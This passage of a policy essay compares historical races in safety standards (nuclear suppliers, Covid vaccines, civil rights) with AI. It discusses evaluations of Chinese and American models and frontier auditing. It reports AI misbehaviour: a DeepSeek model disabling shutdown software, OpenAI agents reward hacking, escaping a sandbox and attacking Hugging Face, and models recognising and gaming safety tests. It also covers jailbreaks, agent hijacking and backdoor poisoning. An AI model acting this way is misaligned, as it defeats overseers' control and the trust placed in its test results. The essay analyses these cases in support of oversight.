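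Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and divided the years after 1945 by how the great powers got on:

| Period | Relations between great powers | Control of the market | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Intense US–Soviet rivalry | Weak | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Milder US–Soviet rivalry | Strong | 2 |
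| 1991–2014 | The United States dominant | Very strong | 1, while South Africa disarmed |

India is Gheorghe's main case from the first period. In 1951 it signed a nuclear agreement with France, then let other Western governments know enough about the talks to worry them. Britain transferred a better reactor design in 1955 and gave India more control over it. While the United States was arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay, India accepted an invitation to Moscow and left the Americans unsure what the Soviets had offered. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to make the sale partly because each feared that the other would do too little to stop an Indian bomb. India refused international safeguards on its imports, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium it had made using a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology.

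The test alarmed the suppliers, and in 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed either not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries without them, or to allow intrusive inspections if they did. This affected South Korea almost at once. It had arranged to get a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada. Under American pressure, France agreed to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold the reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal. By 1981 South Korea had given up trying to acquire the means to build a bomb quickly.

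Romania bought nuclear technology in both periods. In the late 1960s, Canada offered it such a generous package that the head of the Canadian reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978, as American rules tightened, Romania bought equipment for extracting plutonium from a French firm that offered a lower price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. Even with the cartel in place, a strict seller could lose a sale to a lax one. After the Cold War, Romania could no longer find suppliers for the rest of its nuclear programme and turned to civilian power.

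Other scholars explain the same history differently. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, accepts that the distribution of power matters but thinks the growth of treaties and norms, beginning with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, explains the decline more simply. He also suggests that suppliers shared technology freely until India's test showed them the danger, and that they will never be so generous again. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, uses each supplier's strategic position to explain why some states help others towards the bomb. With only ten nuclear-armed states to count, these explanations are hard to separate statistically.

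Despite their disagreement, Gheorghe and Early both attribute the tighter controls to suppliers accepting common rules, whether from a cartel or a treaty. Neither describes a country winning customers by having the strictest safeguards, so the improvement is a case of negotiated cooperation between rivals rather than a race to the top.

Early proposed a test of Gheorghe's theory. If she is right, sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology should rise sharply over 10 to 20 years as several great powers compete again. Gheorghe expected Saudi Arabia to play suppliers off against each other and the United States to relax its terms if China offered easier ones. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear agreement that leaves out the "gold standard", a ban on enrichment and reprocessing, according to NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi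 Arabia* (2026). The agreement also doesn't require the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. It opens a path to enriching uranium up to 20 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

Khaleej Times' *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) noted that Saudi Arabia had long said it could turn to China or Russia instead. That fits Gheorghe's prediction well, but it is only one agreement, and no enrichment plant has changed hands. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), any Saudi enrichment depends on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. AGSI expected the agreement to take effect in December. Regional politics may also explain part of the deal, since President Trump tied it to Saudi recognition of Israel.

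Lower standards can spread among buyers too. The United Arab Emirates had accepted the gold standard, but after the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep enriching uranium, the UAE announced that it no longer felt bound by that commitment. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist, told NPR that Iran would be less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to.

### Covid-19 vaccines

China, Russia and Western countries competed for influence during the Covid-19 pandemic by supplying vaccines. In the first months, importing governments cared at least as much about getting any doses as about safety and effectiveness, so the competition rewarded speed. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large-scale trials had begun, and China gave Sinovac's vaccine to some of its people that summer while trials continued abroad.

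Buyers learned about vaccine quality mainly from trials and regulators. In January 2021 Brazil's Butantan Institute, which was testing the Sinovac vaccine, announced an efficacy of 78 percent. Within a week it reported an efficacy of about 50 percent against all symptomatic cases, including very mild ones. A buyer who relied on the first announcement would have thought the vaccine far more effective than the full data showed.

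The World Health Organization (WHO) offered a common check on COVID-19 vaccines through its emergency use listing. Its experts review trial data and manufacturing quality, and many countries without a strong regulator rely on the result. The WHO listed the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December 2020, China's Sinopharm vaccine in May 2021 and Sinovac's in June. Its review of Sinovac's vaccine included a plant inspection, and it reported 51 percent efficacy against symptomatic disease and 100 percent against severe disease in the group studied. The WHO did not list Sputnik V during the emergency, and it suspended its review in 2021 after inspectors found problems at a Russian factory.

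The listing gave China's manufacturers a reason to open their data and factories to outsiders, since it also allowed them to supply COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines. In that respect, the competition worked like a race to the top. But dozens of countries approved Sputnik V without a listing, and a government with no other doses on offer could hardly wait for the best-tested vaccine.

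Meanwhile, the US military secretly used fake social media accounts in 2020 and 2021 to spread doubt about Chinese aid in the Philippines and counter China's growing influence there. Posing as Filipinos, the accounts disparaged Chinese face masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, the first that the Philippines could get. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed the campaign and identified at least 300 of the accounts on X, formerly Twitter.

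The first Sinovac shipment reached Manila on 28 February 2021, three months before the WHO listed the vaccine, so Filipinos had little independent information to set against the propaganda. In terms of the worked example, the campaign reduced q, the chance that buyers can recognise the better product, without improving any American vaccine. Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* argued that the campaign also damaged the reputation of the United States. No one knows how many people refused a vaccine because of the posts.

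The Pentagon later admitted to the Philippine government that it had run the campaign, according to a former presidential spokesman cited in Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made 'missteps' in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). The document he described called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities" and said that oversight had improved since 2022, The Express Tribune reported. The campaign was exposed about three years after it ended, too late to affect which vaccine people chose.

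### Civil rights in the Cold War

States also compete for a good reputation even when they have nothing to sell. The historian Mary Dudziak argued in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988), and in the book *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), that this competition helped push the US government towards racial reform. The United States presented itself as the leader of the free world while southern states enforced segregation by law. Soviet propaganda publicised lynchings and segregated schools, and newspapers in Asia and Africa covered them. American diplomats reported that the stories were reducing support for the country among newly independent states.

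In 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief in Brown v. Board of Education, arguing that racial discrimination supplied "grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and quoting the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, on the harm to foreign relations. When the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954, the government's Voice of America quickly broadcast the news abroad. In 1957 a mob and the governor of Arkansas blocked Black students from a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent troops and told the nation that its enemies were "gloating over this incident".

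Foreign audiences could see much of what was happening because officials in Washington did not control the evidence. Black activists staged protests that foreign reporters covered, and African diplomats experienced segregation when restaurants along the highway from New York to Washington refused to serve them. The activists took most of the risk and made most of the demands. Dudziak argues that the Cold War gave federal officials their own reason to respond, not that it produced the movement.

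The US government responded with reform, but it also tried to manage the country's image abroad. It published a pamphlet for foreign readers that described race relations as steady democratic progress. It also withdrew the passport of Paul Robeson, a Black singer and actor who criticised American racism abroad. Silencing a critic could protect the country's image with far less political trouble than desegregating a school district.

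Schools changed much more slowly than the law. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), Gerald Rosenberg found that in the 1963–64 school year, almost a decade after *Brown*, only about 1.2 percent of Black schoolchildren in the 11 states of the former Confederacy attended school with white children. The figure rose quickly only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the federal government could withhold money from segregated schools. By then the ruling had been improving America's reputation abroad for ten years.

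Dudziak also shows that foreign pressure favoured reforms that foreigners could easily see. Ending legal segregation answered the most damaging criticism, while poverty and unequal housing were less visible from abroad and easier to explain away. The pressure faded once the major civil rights laws had passed and the Vietnam War had come to dominate the country's image. The Soviet Union didn't respond by improving its own record on rights, so the rivalry raised American standards without starting a race.

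### Trade competition and national standards

A few cases can't show what competition usually does, so researchers have also compared many countries. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, studied 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that when other countries' labor standards fell, a country's own tended to fall too. The link was stronger for practices, such as enforcement, than for written laws, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak.

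Such a statistical link implies that countries would copy each other's improvements as well as each other's cuts. By itself, it therefore fits a race to the bottom when standards are falling and would fit a race to the top if they were rising.

Importing countries can help raise labour standards in the countries they buy from. *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) examined 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong legal protection for workers tended to have stronger labour laws themselves. The effect on actual practice was weaker, perhaps because an importing government can check foreign laws far more easily than conditions in foreign factories. Together with Davies and Vadlamannati's result, this suggests that pressure from importing countries improves the laws while competition on cost erodes enforcement.

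Porter (1999), in *Trade Competition and Pollution Standards*, described a third possibility, being "stuck at the bottom". He saw little evidence that trade was dragging down environmental standards in rich countries. The problem was in rapidly industrialising countries, where governments held back from raising or enforcing standards for fear of losing exports to competitors. Two Fast states in the worked example are stuck in the same way. Competition can do this kind of harm without lowering any standard, so a search for standards that have fallen would miss it, especially in a new field where few standards exist yet.

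### What separated the upward cases from the downward ones

The cases differ most in who suffers from a low standard. Drivers want cars that protect them, and health ministries want vaccines that work. A government that hopes to build a bomb wants weak safeguards, and the danger falls mostly on its neighbours. Indian officials knew exactly how strict each nuclear supplier was and used this to get looser terms. Better information helps only if the customer prefers the higher standard. Otherwise, someone else has to insist on it, as the superpowers did after 1974.

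The evaluators' independence and timing also mattered. ADAC and Euro NCAP didn't sell cars, and they published results that buyers could compare before choosing one. The WHO was similarly independent, but it ruled on Sinovac's vaccine after many governments had placed orders. Foreign audiences judged American race relations through a press that Washington couldn't control, though they saw laws and confrontations more clearly than daily life.

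Even good information raises standards only if the lagging side has no easier way to recover than improving. A car company couldn't argue its way out of a one-star rating, so it had to improve the car or sell it elsewhere. But the Pentagon could easily run a secret campaign against Sinovac's vaccine, and the State Department could take away a critic's passport. States have more such options than companies do, including secrecy, propaganda and control over who may speak abroad.

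The cases also differed in how much rivals stood to gain from lower standards. Unsafe cars gave Landwind and Brilliance lower costs but no strategic advantage, so losing customers was reason enough to change or leave. In the nuclear case, each superpower also wanted to keep the other out of India, and during the pandemic governments wanted influence as well as sales. AI resembles cars in some respects and reactors in others. A hospital that buys an unreliable model suffers the consequences itself, but if someone uses a model to design a pathogen, most of the victims will have had no say in which model to buy.

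## What outsiders can see of an AI system's safety

The German motoring club ADAC could crash-test a Landwind car without asking the manufacturer how it was built. Outside evaluators can likewise test some AI models without asking the developer how they were built. But they can't watch a training run from outside, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A race to the top needs buyers who can tell careful developers from careless ones despite these limits.

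### Credence goods and costly signals

AI safety is a credence good, which means that buyers learn little about it from using a model. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a customer who uses it for a year without trouble learns almost nothing about that risk.

Sellers of such goods can try to prove their quality with a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive for a seller without that quality. The signal has to cost a careless developer more than it would gain by sending it, but cost a careful developer less than it would gain. A high cost alone isn't enough, because careless developers can be rich too.

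In the earlier example of two states, suppose the export market is worth 60 and buyers recognise the Careful state 90 percent of the time. The Careful state can then expect 54 and the Fast state 6. If the Fast state can make itself look careful, buyers have to guess, and each state gets 30. The disguise moves 24 from the Careful state to the Fast one. A signal therefore lets buyers tell the two states apart only if it costs the Careful state less than 24 and the Fast state more than 24.

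This table ranks six signals, starting with the one that is cheapest to fake:

| Signal | What a careless developer would have to do to fake it |
|---|---|
| Pledge | Make a promise and quietly break it |
| Safety framework | Set vague limits, or rewrite them when a model reaches them |
| System card | Run weak tests, or leave out bad results |
| Third-party evaluation | Prepare the model for likely tests, or restrict what the tester can reach and publish |
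| Delayed or withheld release | Give up revenue and let rivals catch up |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Hide problems from people who work inside the company |

A developer that breaks a pledge loses some reputation, but only if outsiders notice. A safety framework takes more work than a pledge and names particular tests, but the developer decides what counts as passing and can rewrite the document, as Anthropic did. States can also signal a commitment to safety with little effort, such as by signing a summit declaration or passing a law that regulators rarely enforce.

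A system card, a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, contains numbers that others can check, but the developer chooses which numbers to include. DeepSeek's own figures for its V4 Pro model put it level with American models about two months old. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found it about eight months behind on benchmarks that CAISI had fixed in advance. Both comparisons measured capability, which is relatively easy to test. Outsiders often have no safety results to check. The research firm SemiAnalysis found model-specific safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese releases, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

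Withholding a finished model can be evidence that a developer believes in the danger, because the developer gives up sales. But outsiders have to know that the model was ready and that customers wanted it. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because of the risk of misuse, and released it that November. The company had no commercial product at the time, so it lost little revenue by waiting, and some critics called the delay publicity.

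Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and see its models, staff and decisions from day to day. The developer could deceive them only if its own employees helped or kept quiet. But if the evaluators aren't free to publish, because the developer can dismiss them or edit their findings, outsiders learn little more from them than from a system card.

### How a third-party evaluation works

In a third-party evaluation, an organization other than the developer chooses a possible harm, builds tasks that would reveal it, runs the model on them and compares its results with other models' results. One of CAISI's tests concerns agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. CAISI gives the agent a simulated workspace with emails, calendar entries and documents, plants an attack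 in one of them, and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from a Beijing company. The testers collected 31 public attacks, found which one worked best against each model tested in practice scenarios, and then measured how often that attack succeeded in new scenarios. A real attacker would also choose the attack that worked best, so an average over all 31 would make models look safer than they are. The testers also ran an automated system that searched for attacks tailored to each model.

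The results depend on the evaluator's access. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart. Both need a developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release. Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated in late 2024, when UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor tested their models. CAISI has since tested American models with outer safeguards switched off, such as filters that block dangerous requests. These tests show what a model could do for someone who got past the filters, which an ordinary customer can't measure. CAISI needs no permission to test Chinese models with open weights. It downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers.

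Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research get whatever access they can negotiate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. This arrangement is awkward for evaluators because they need the developer's goodwill to do the next test.

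China has had no close equivalent to CAISI. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the network of institutions China presents as its counterpart to Western AI safety institutes mainly represented the country abroad. The network did not appear to have a structure for testing frontier models itself.

Some Chinese organizations do test models, though. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun used the public interface open to any customer and said that DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access. The model did better than earlier versions on several tests, including one involving blackmail. But when warned that shutdown was imminent,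 it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of trials, falling to 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

Fangcun published these unflattering results in China, where DeepSeek is a national champion. Fangcun's chief executive presented them carefully. He told the state-run Global Times that the evaluation aimed to highlight problems common to large models, and didn't mean Fangcun had found safety problems specific to DeepSeek.

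### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Its main safety and security results were bad for DeepSeek:

| Test | DeepSeek's most secure model | American reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| Followed a hijacker's instructions, relative rate | 12 | 1 |

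A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. In the simulated hijackings, agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The announcement of these numbers was openly partisan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by CAISI, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and one of CAISI's stated purposes is to advance American leadership in AI. The report also measured how often models repeated Chinese government narratives, which has little to do with the chance of a catastrophe. A foreign buyer had good reason to wonder whether CAISI would have published the opposite result.

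Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* criticizes the report for blurring three situations. Someone who uses DeepSeek's own app sends data to China, someone who runs the weights at home sends nothing, and someone who uses another company's servers has to trust that company with their data. This is a fair criticism of the report's broad warnings about national security. It doesn't undermine the jailbreak and hijacking results, because CAISI got those from weights it ran itself, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* noted. A hijacked agent can steal passwords just as easily wherever its server is located.

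DeepSeek's own figures also support part of CAISI's finding. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure from the company's technical papers that puts its jailbreak rate at up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said a separate "risk control system" had fixed this, but China Media Project researchers who tried the model on DeepSeek's website still obtained instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax. A developer has no reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so DeepSeek's admission is better evidence than another American test would be. It supports the direction of CAISI's result more than the size of the gap.

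CAISI's later reports read less like advocacy. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The May report covered capability and cost but not safety. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship.

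CAISI tested the safety of GLM-5.2 in its July 2026 assessment, with mixed results. None of the public attacks hijacked the model, and it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards or hijacking, so buyers learned more about both from a rival government's tests than from the company.

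When CAISI compared the models' safeguards, it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models as the public uses them, including the developers' extra filters. It acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might give different results, so the comparison may make GLM-5.2 look more dangerous than it is for customers of that service. The comparison is fair, or even generous to GLM-5.2, for a company that downloads the weights, since anyone who controls the weights can strip out the refusals.

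British participation made the next test harder to dismiss as American propaganda. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 attacked a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure capability, so readers could not compare the safeguards. The capability gap also does not clearly show which models are safer, because a weaker attacker does less damage if its safeguards fail.

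In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. US senator Budd (2026) wrote to two officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. CAISI later published the July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. While defending open publication, Budd praised the earlier DeepSeek research for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". An evaluator whose supporters value it for this will have trouble convincing buyers in Beijing, or perhaps in Jakarta, that it is neutral.

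A Chinese developer may not be able to satisfy American critics with any test result. In November a joint report on Chinese AI models, released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that their behaviour could differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The worry has a technical basis. A commentary in War on the Rocks cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in a mid-sized model. Security teams that don't know the trigger may be unable to find the backdoor, even if they have the model's weights. But backdoors in American models may be just as hard to find, and if a state accepts this argument only against its rival, the rival has nothing to gain from better scores.

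### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a June study of it by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. Neo ran an Anthropic test on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The test places a model in fictional situations that threaten its goals or continued operation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its written reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Within months, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly American levels. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent for awareness and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent.

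News reports differed on what the models did with this awareness. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, wrote that they adjusted their behaviour. Chow reported only that they recognised the tests, and quoted Neo's founder on what it would mean if they behaved differently after deployment. The difference matters because recognising a test can be harmless. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models from seven families, found that detecting a test and changing safety-related behaviour can diverge substantially. It concludes that benchmark scores become "optimistic upper bounds" on how safely a model will behave in use.

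A little arithmetic shows how much a published score could mislead. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction d of real situations, but recognises a fraction r of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then see a misbehaviour rate of d(1 − r), and the real rate is the published one divided by 1 − r. These figures for two invented models show the effect:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
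| Misbehaviour in tests | 2% | 4% |
| Tests recognised | 80% | 40% |
| Real misbehaviour if recognition changes nothing | 2% | 4% |
| Real misbehaviour if recognition always produces good behaviour | 10% | 6.7% |

Model A is either twice as safe as Model B or about 50% more dangerous, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which. A model could also look more dangerous than it is if it takes a test scenario for fiction and plays the villain because the story seems to call for one.

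A wrong ranking harms a race to the top more than a vague score does, because a developer whose model recognises more tests could win customers from one whose model is safer. Fangcun warned of a similar problem in its own work, where the DeepSeek model often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated.

Evaluators can respond by making tests look more like ordinary work, or by studying records of real use, which only the developer or a large customer has. Open weights also let researchers look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, try to suppress those signs, and see whether its behaviour changes. Fangcun's chief executive told Global Times that closed systems limit what independent researchers can examine. On this one measure, Chinese developers that release their weights are easier to check than their American competitors.

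### Risks that arise before there is a customer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, a virtual environment that is supposed to have no internet access. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the agents got out through an internal tool for installing software, which did have internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause, meaning that the agents pursued a high score in a way the testers hadn't intended.

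METR investigated the attack independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to work out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fought them off, though it took real effort.

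No customer was using these agents for the task, and no test of a released product would have revealed the danger. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI later said it found out only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. The public learned of the attack because the victim was another company and chose to disclose it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to tell them.

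Nobody outside China knows whether its laboratories have had a similar accident. Colville read their 2026 technical papers and found no report of an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming another organization, though the papers do describe related behaviour. DeepSeek, the most forthcoming, wrote that a model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the company blocked its access, had tried to forge official system instructions, and had brought down internal systems. MiniMax has published nothing on whether its agents try to leave their sandboxes.

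Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents. Colville thinks the Chinese system also makes a victim less likely to speak out as Hugging Face did. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws its model had found, but later took it down and said it would report future findings through state databases.

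Counting incidents is a poor way to compare countries. A buyer who did so would now rank American laboratories as more dangerous, because the Hugging Face attack and an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal are publicly known. They may be more dangerous, since they build more capable agents. But the count also penalises disclosure, and a company that expects this has a reason to keep its next accident quiet.

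Internal use is hidden for similar reasons. A developer can use a new model for its own research and software before selling access to anyone, and Brundage and colleagues stress that the model can cause harm even if no outsider ever uses it. Military systems are even harder to see because their owners want them hidden. Under an executive order of June 2026, American agencies are developing a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Foreigners have no published score to help them judge whether either side is keeping Trump and Xi's agreement on human involvement in military decisions.

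The worked example used a single number, q, for how well buyers could recognise the Careful state. In practice each risk has its own q. It may be well above 0.5 for a chatbot's jailbreak resistance and close to 0.5 for how a laboratory contains its agents in training. Competition for customers could therefore make chatbots harder to jailbreak while developers save time by doing less on containment, because buyers wouldn't notice.

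### Audits that rivals could both accept

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts use confidential information to verify what a company claims about its safety and security. The audit would cover the whole organization, including internal use, computer security and how managers make safety decisions. Its findings would expire when the audit's assumptions no longer held, since a company can change a model within days.

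The proposal has four assurance levels. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a single system. At the second, they see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out or sell such assessments, so they have a stake in the idea, but they are frank about how far current practice falls short.

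The main objection to outside audits is that an auditor who can examine a model's internals, training methods and weak points can leak them or be targeted by thieves. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers who test their defences. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could summarise documents that are too sensitive to hand over. The public could get a redacted report, while the board and sometimes regulators got the full one. Technical methods may also help. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has announced an agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying data and models without copying them.

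These replies are convincing for companies under one legal system. A confidentiality agreement works because a court can punish whoever breaks it, but no court could punish Chinese or American intelligence for using what an auditor had seen. Rival governments also suspect each other of deliberate deception, and only the highest assurance level would rule that out.

Rivals could start with checks that expose few secrets. An auditor can check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, or whether a company logs what its agents do, without seeing the model's weights or learning how the company trained it. An auditor checking the sandbox might have found the software tool through which OpenAI's agents escaped. Each country could use its own auditors, working from a common checklist, though the other side would still have to trust them. Evaluators in third countries could test released models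 from both sides, as Neo Research did from Singapore.

During the pandemic, Sinovac let WHO inspectors into its factory, which is a precedent for certification by a neutral body. But a WHO listing made a vaccine eligible for supply to COVAX, and AI has no comparable purchaser. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, and CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US federal government, on testing AI at the point of purchase. But a Chinese developer with little hope of an American government contract would gain nothing from passing those tests. Chinese companies would allow inspections only if countries that buy from both China and the United States demanded them.

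## Whether foreign customers reward safety

Customers who care enough about safety to demand inspections should also be willing to buy the safer of two systems when the other is cheaper or more capable. In a race to the top, the supplier that loses the sale then has to make its system safer.

A case counts as full evidence only if a buyer chose or dropped a supplier because of safety and the supplier then changed its conduct. If only one of these happened, the evidence is partial. This standard misses suppliers that improve before they lose any sales, as SAIC may have done when it delayed its European launch. But without it, almost any purchase of American or Chinese AI could be counted as rewarding safety, since buyers seldom explain their choices and both governments call their products trustworthy.

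### The June 2026 access ban

In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access to two of the world's most capable AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable, released on 9 June, is the same underlying model as Mythos, with added safeguards that block or redirect sensitive requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Mythos was available only to vetted cyber defenders and research partners, according to the Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026).

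Amazon then told the government that it had found a jailbreak that gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos, according to CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including American ones, to be sure of complying. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

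Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It called the jailbreak simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. It argued that the government could use the same standard to stop every new release in the industry.

American organizations regained access first. In late June the Commerce Department let about 100 of them that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks".

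Foreign customers and their governments complained about losing access. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected customers in Britain and raised the question of technological sovereignty. Technology executives in Asia advertised their own models as alternatives, and European lawmakers renewed calls for independence from American suppliers. One of the lawmakers, Christophe Grudler, said the episode proved that the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies".

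On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable on how to answer such complaints. Reuters reviewed the cable, and The Straits Times published its report as *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech ‘kill switch’*. In the cable, Rubio denied that the government had a "magic button" and argued that pausing narrow uses of a powerful technology, or asking for 30 days of testing before release, was not a kill switch. The 30 days referred to an executive order of 2 June, in which President Trump had asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for cybersecurity tests.

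The cable's argument is stronger for the tests than for the ban. A testing period delays a product that no customer depends on yet, whereas the ban withdrew one that was already on sale and covered every use by every foreigner. Fable had been available for only three days, which limited the damage, but the National Law Review warned of disruption for companies whose software switches automatically to the newest model.

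The danger was real enough to justify some caution. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, told Reuters he sympathised with the reasons for restricting models that can speed up complex hacking. But the order sorted users by nationality, so it treated an unknown American as safer than a British hospital or one of Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Foreign buyers could reasonably conclude that their access might be restricted again for reasons unrelated to safety. Fishman made this point about Europe, where officials had already seen the administration use tariffs and sanctions against friendly countries. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said of the Americans, "They have not shown us any indication that they are reliable partners."

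Withdrawing a model can cancel the reward for caution. Suppose a company would pay 10 a year more for a safer supplier, and a sudden withdrawal of the model would cost it 60. If the company expects a withdrawal more often than once every six years, it does better with a careless supplier that never withdraws anything. The careful supplier can reduce this disadvantage by testing before release, giving notice, and publishing the conditions under which it would suspend a model, but Washington did none of these things in June.

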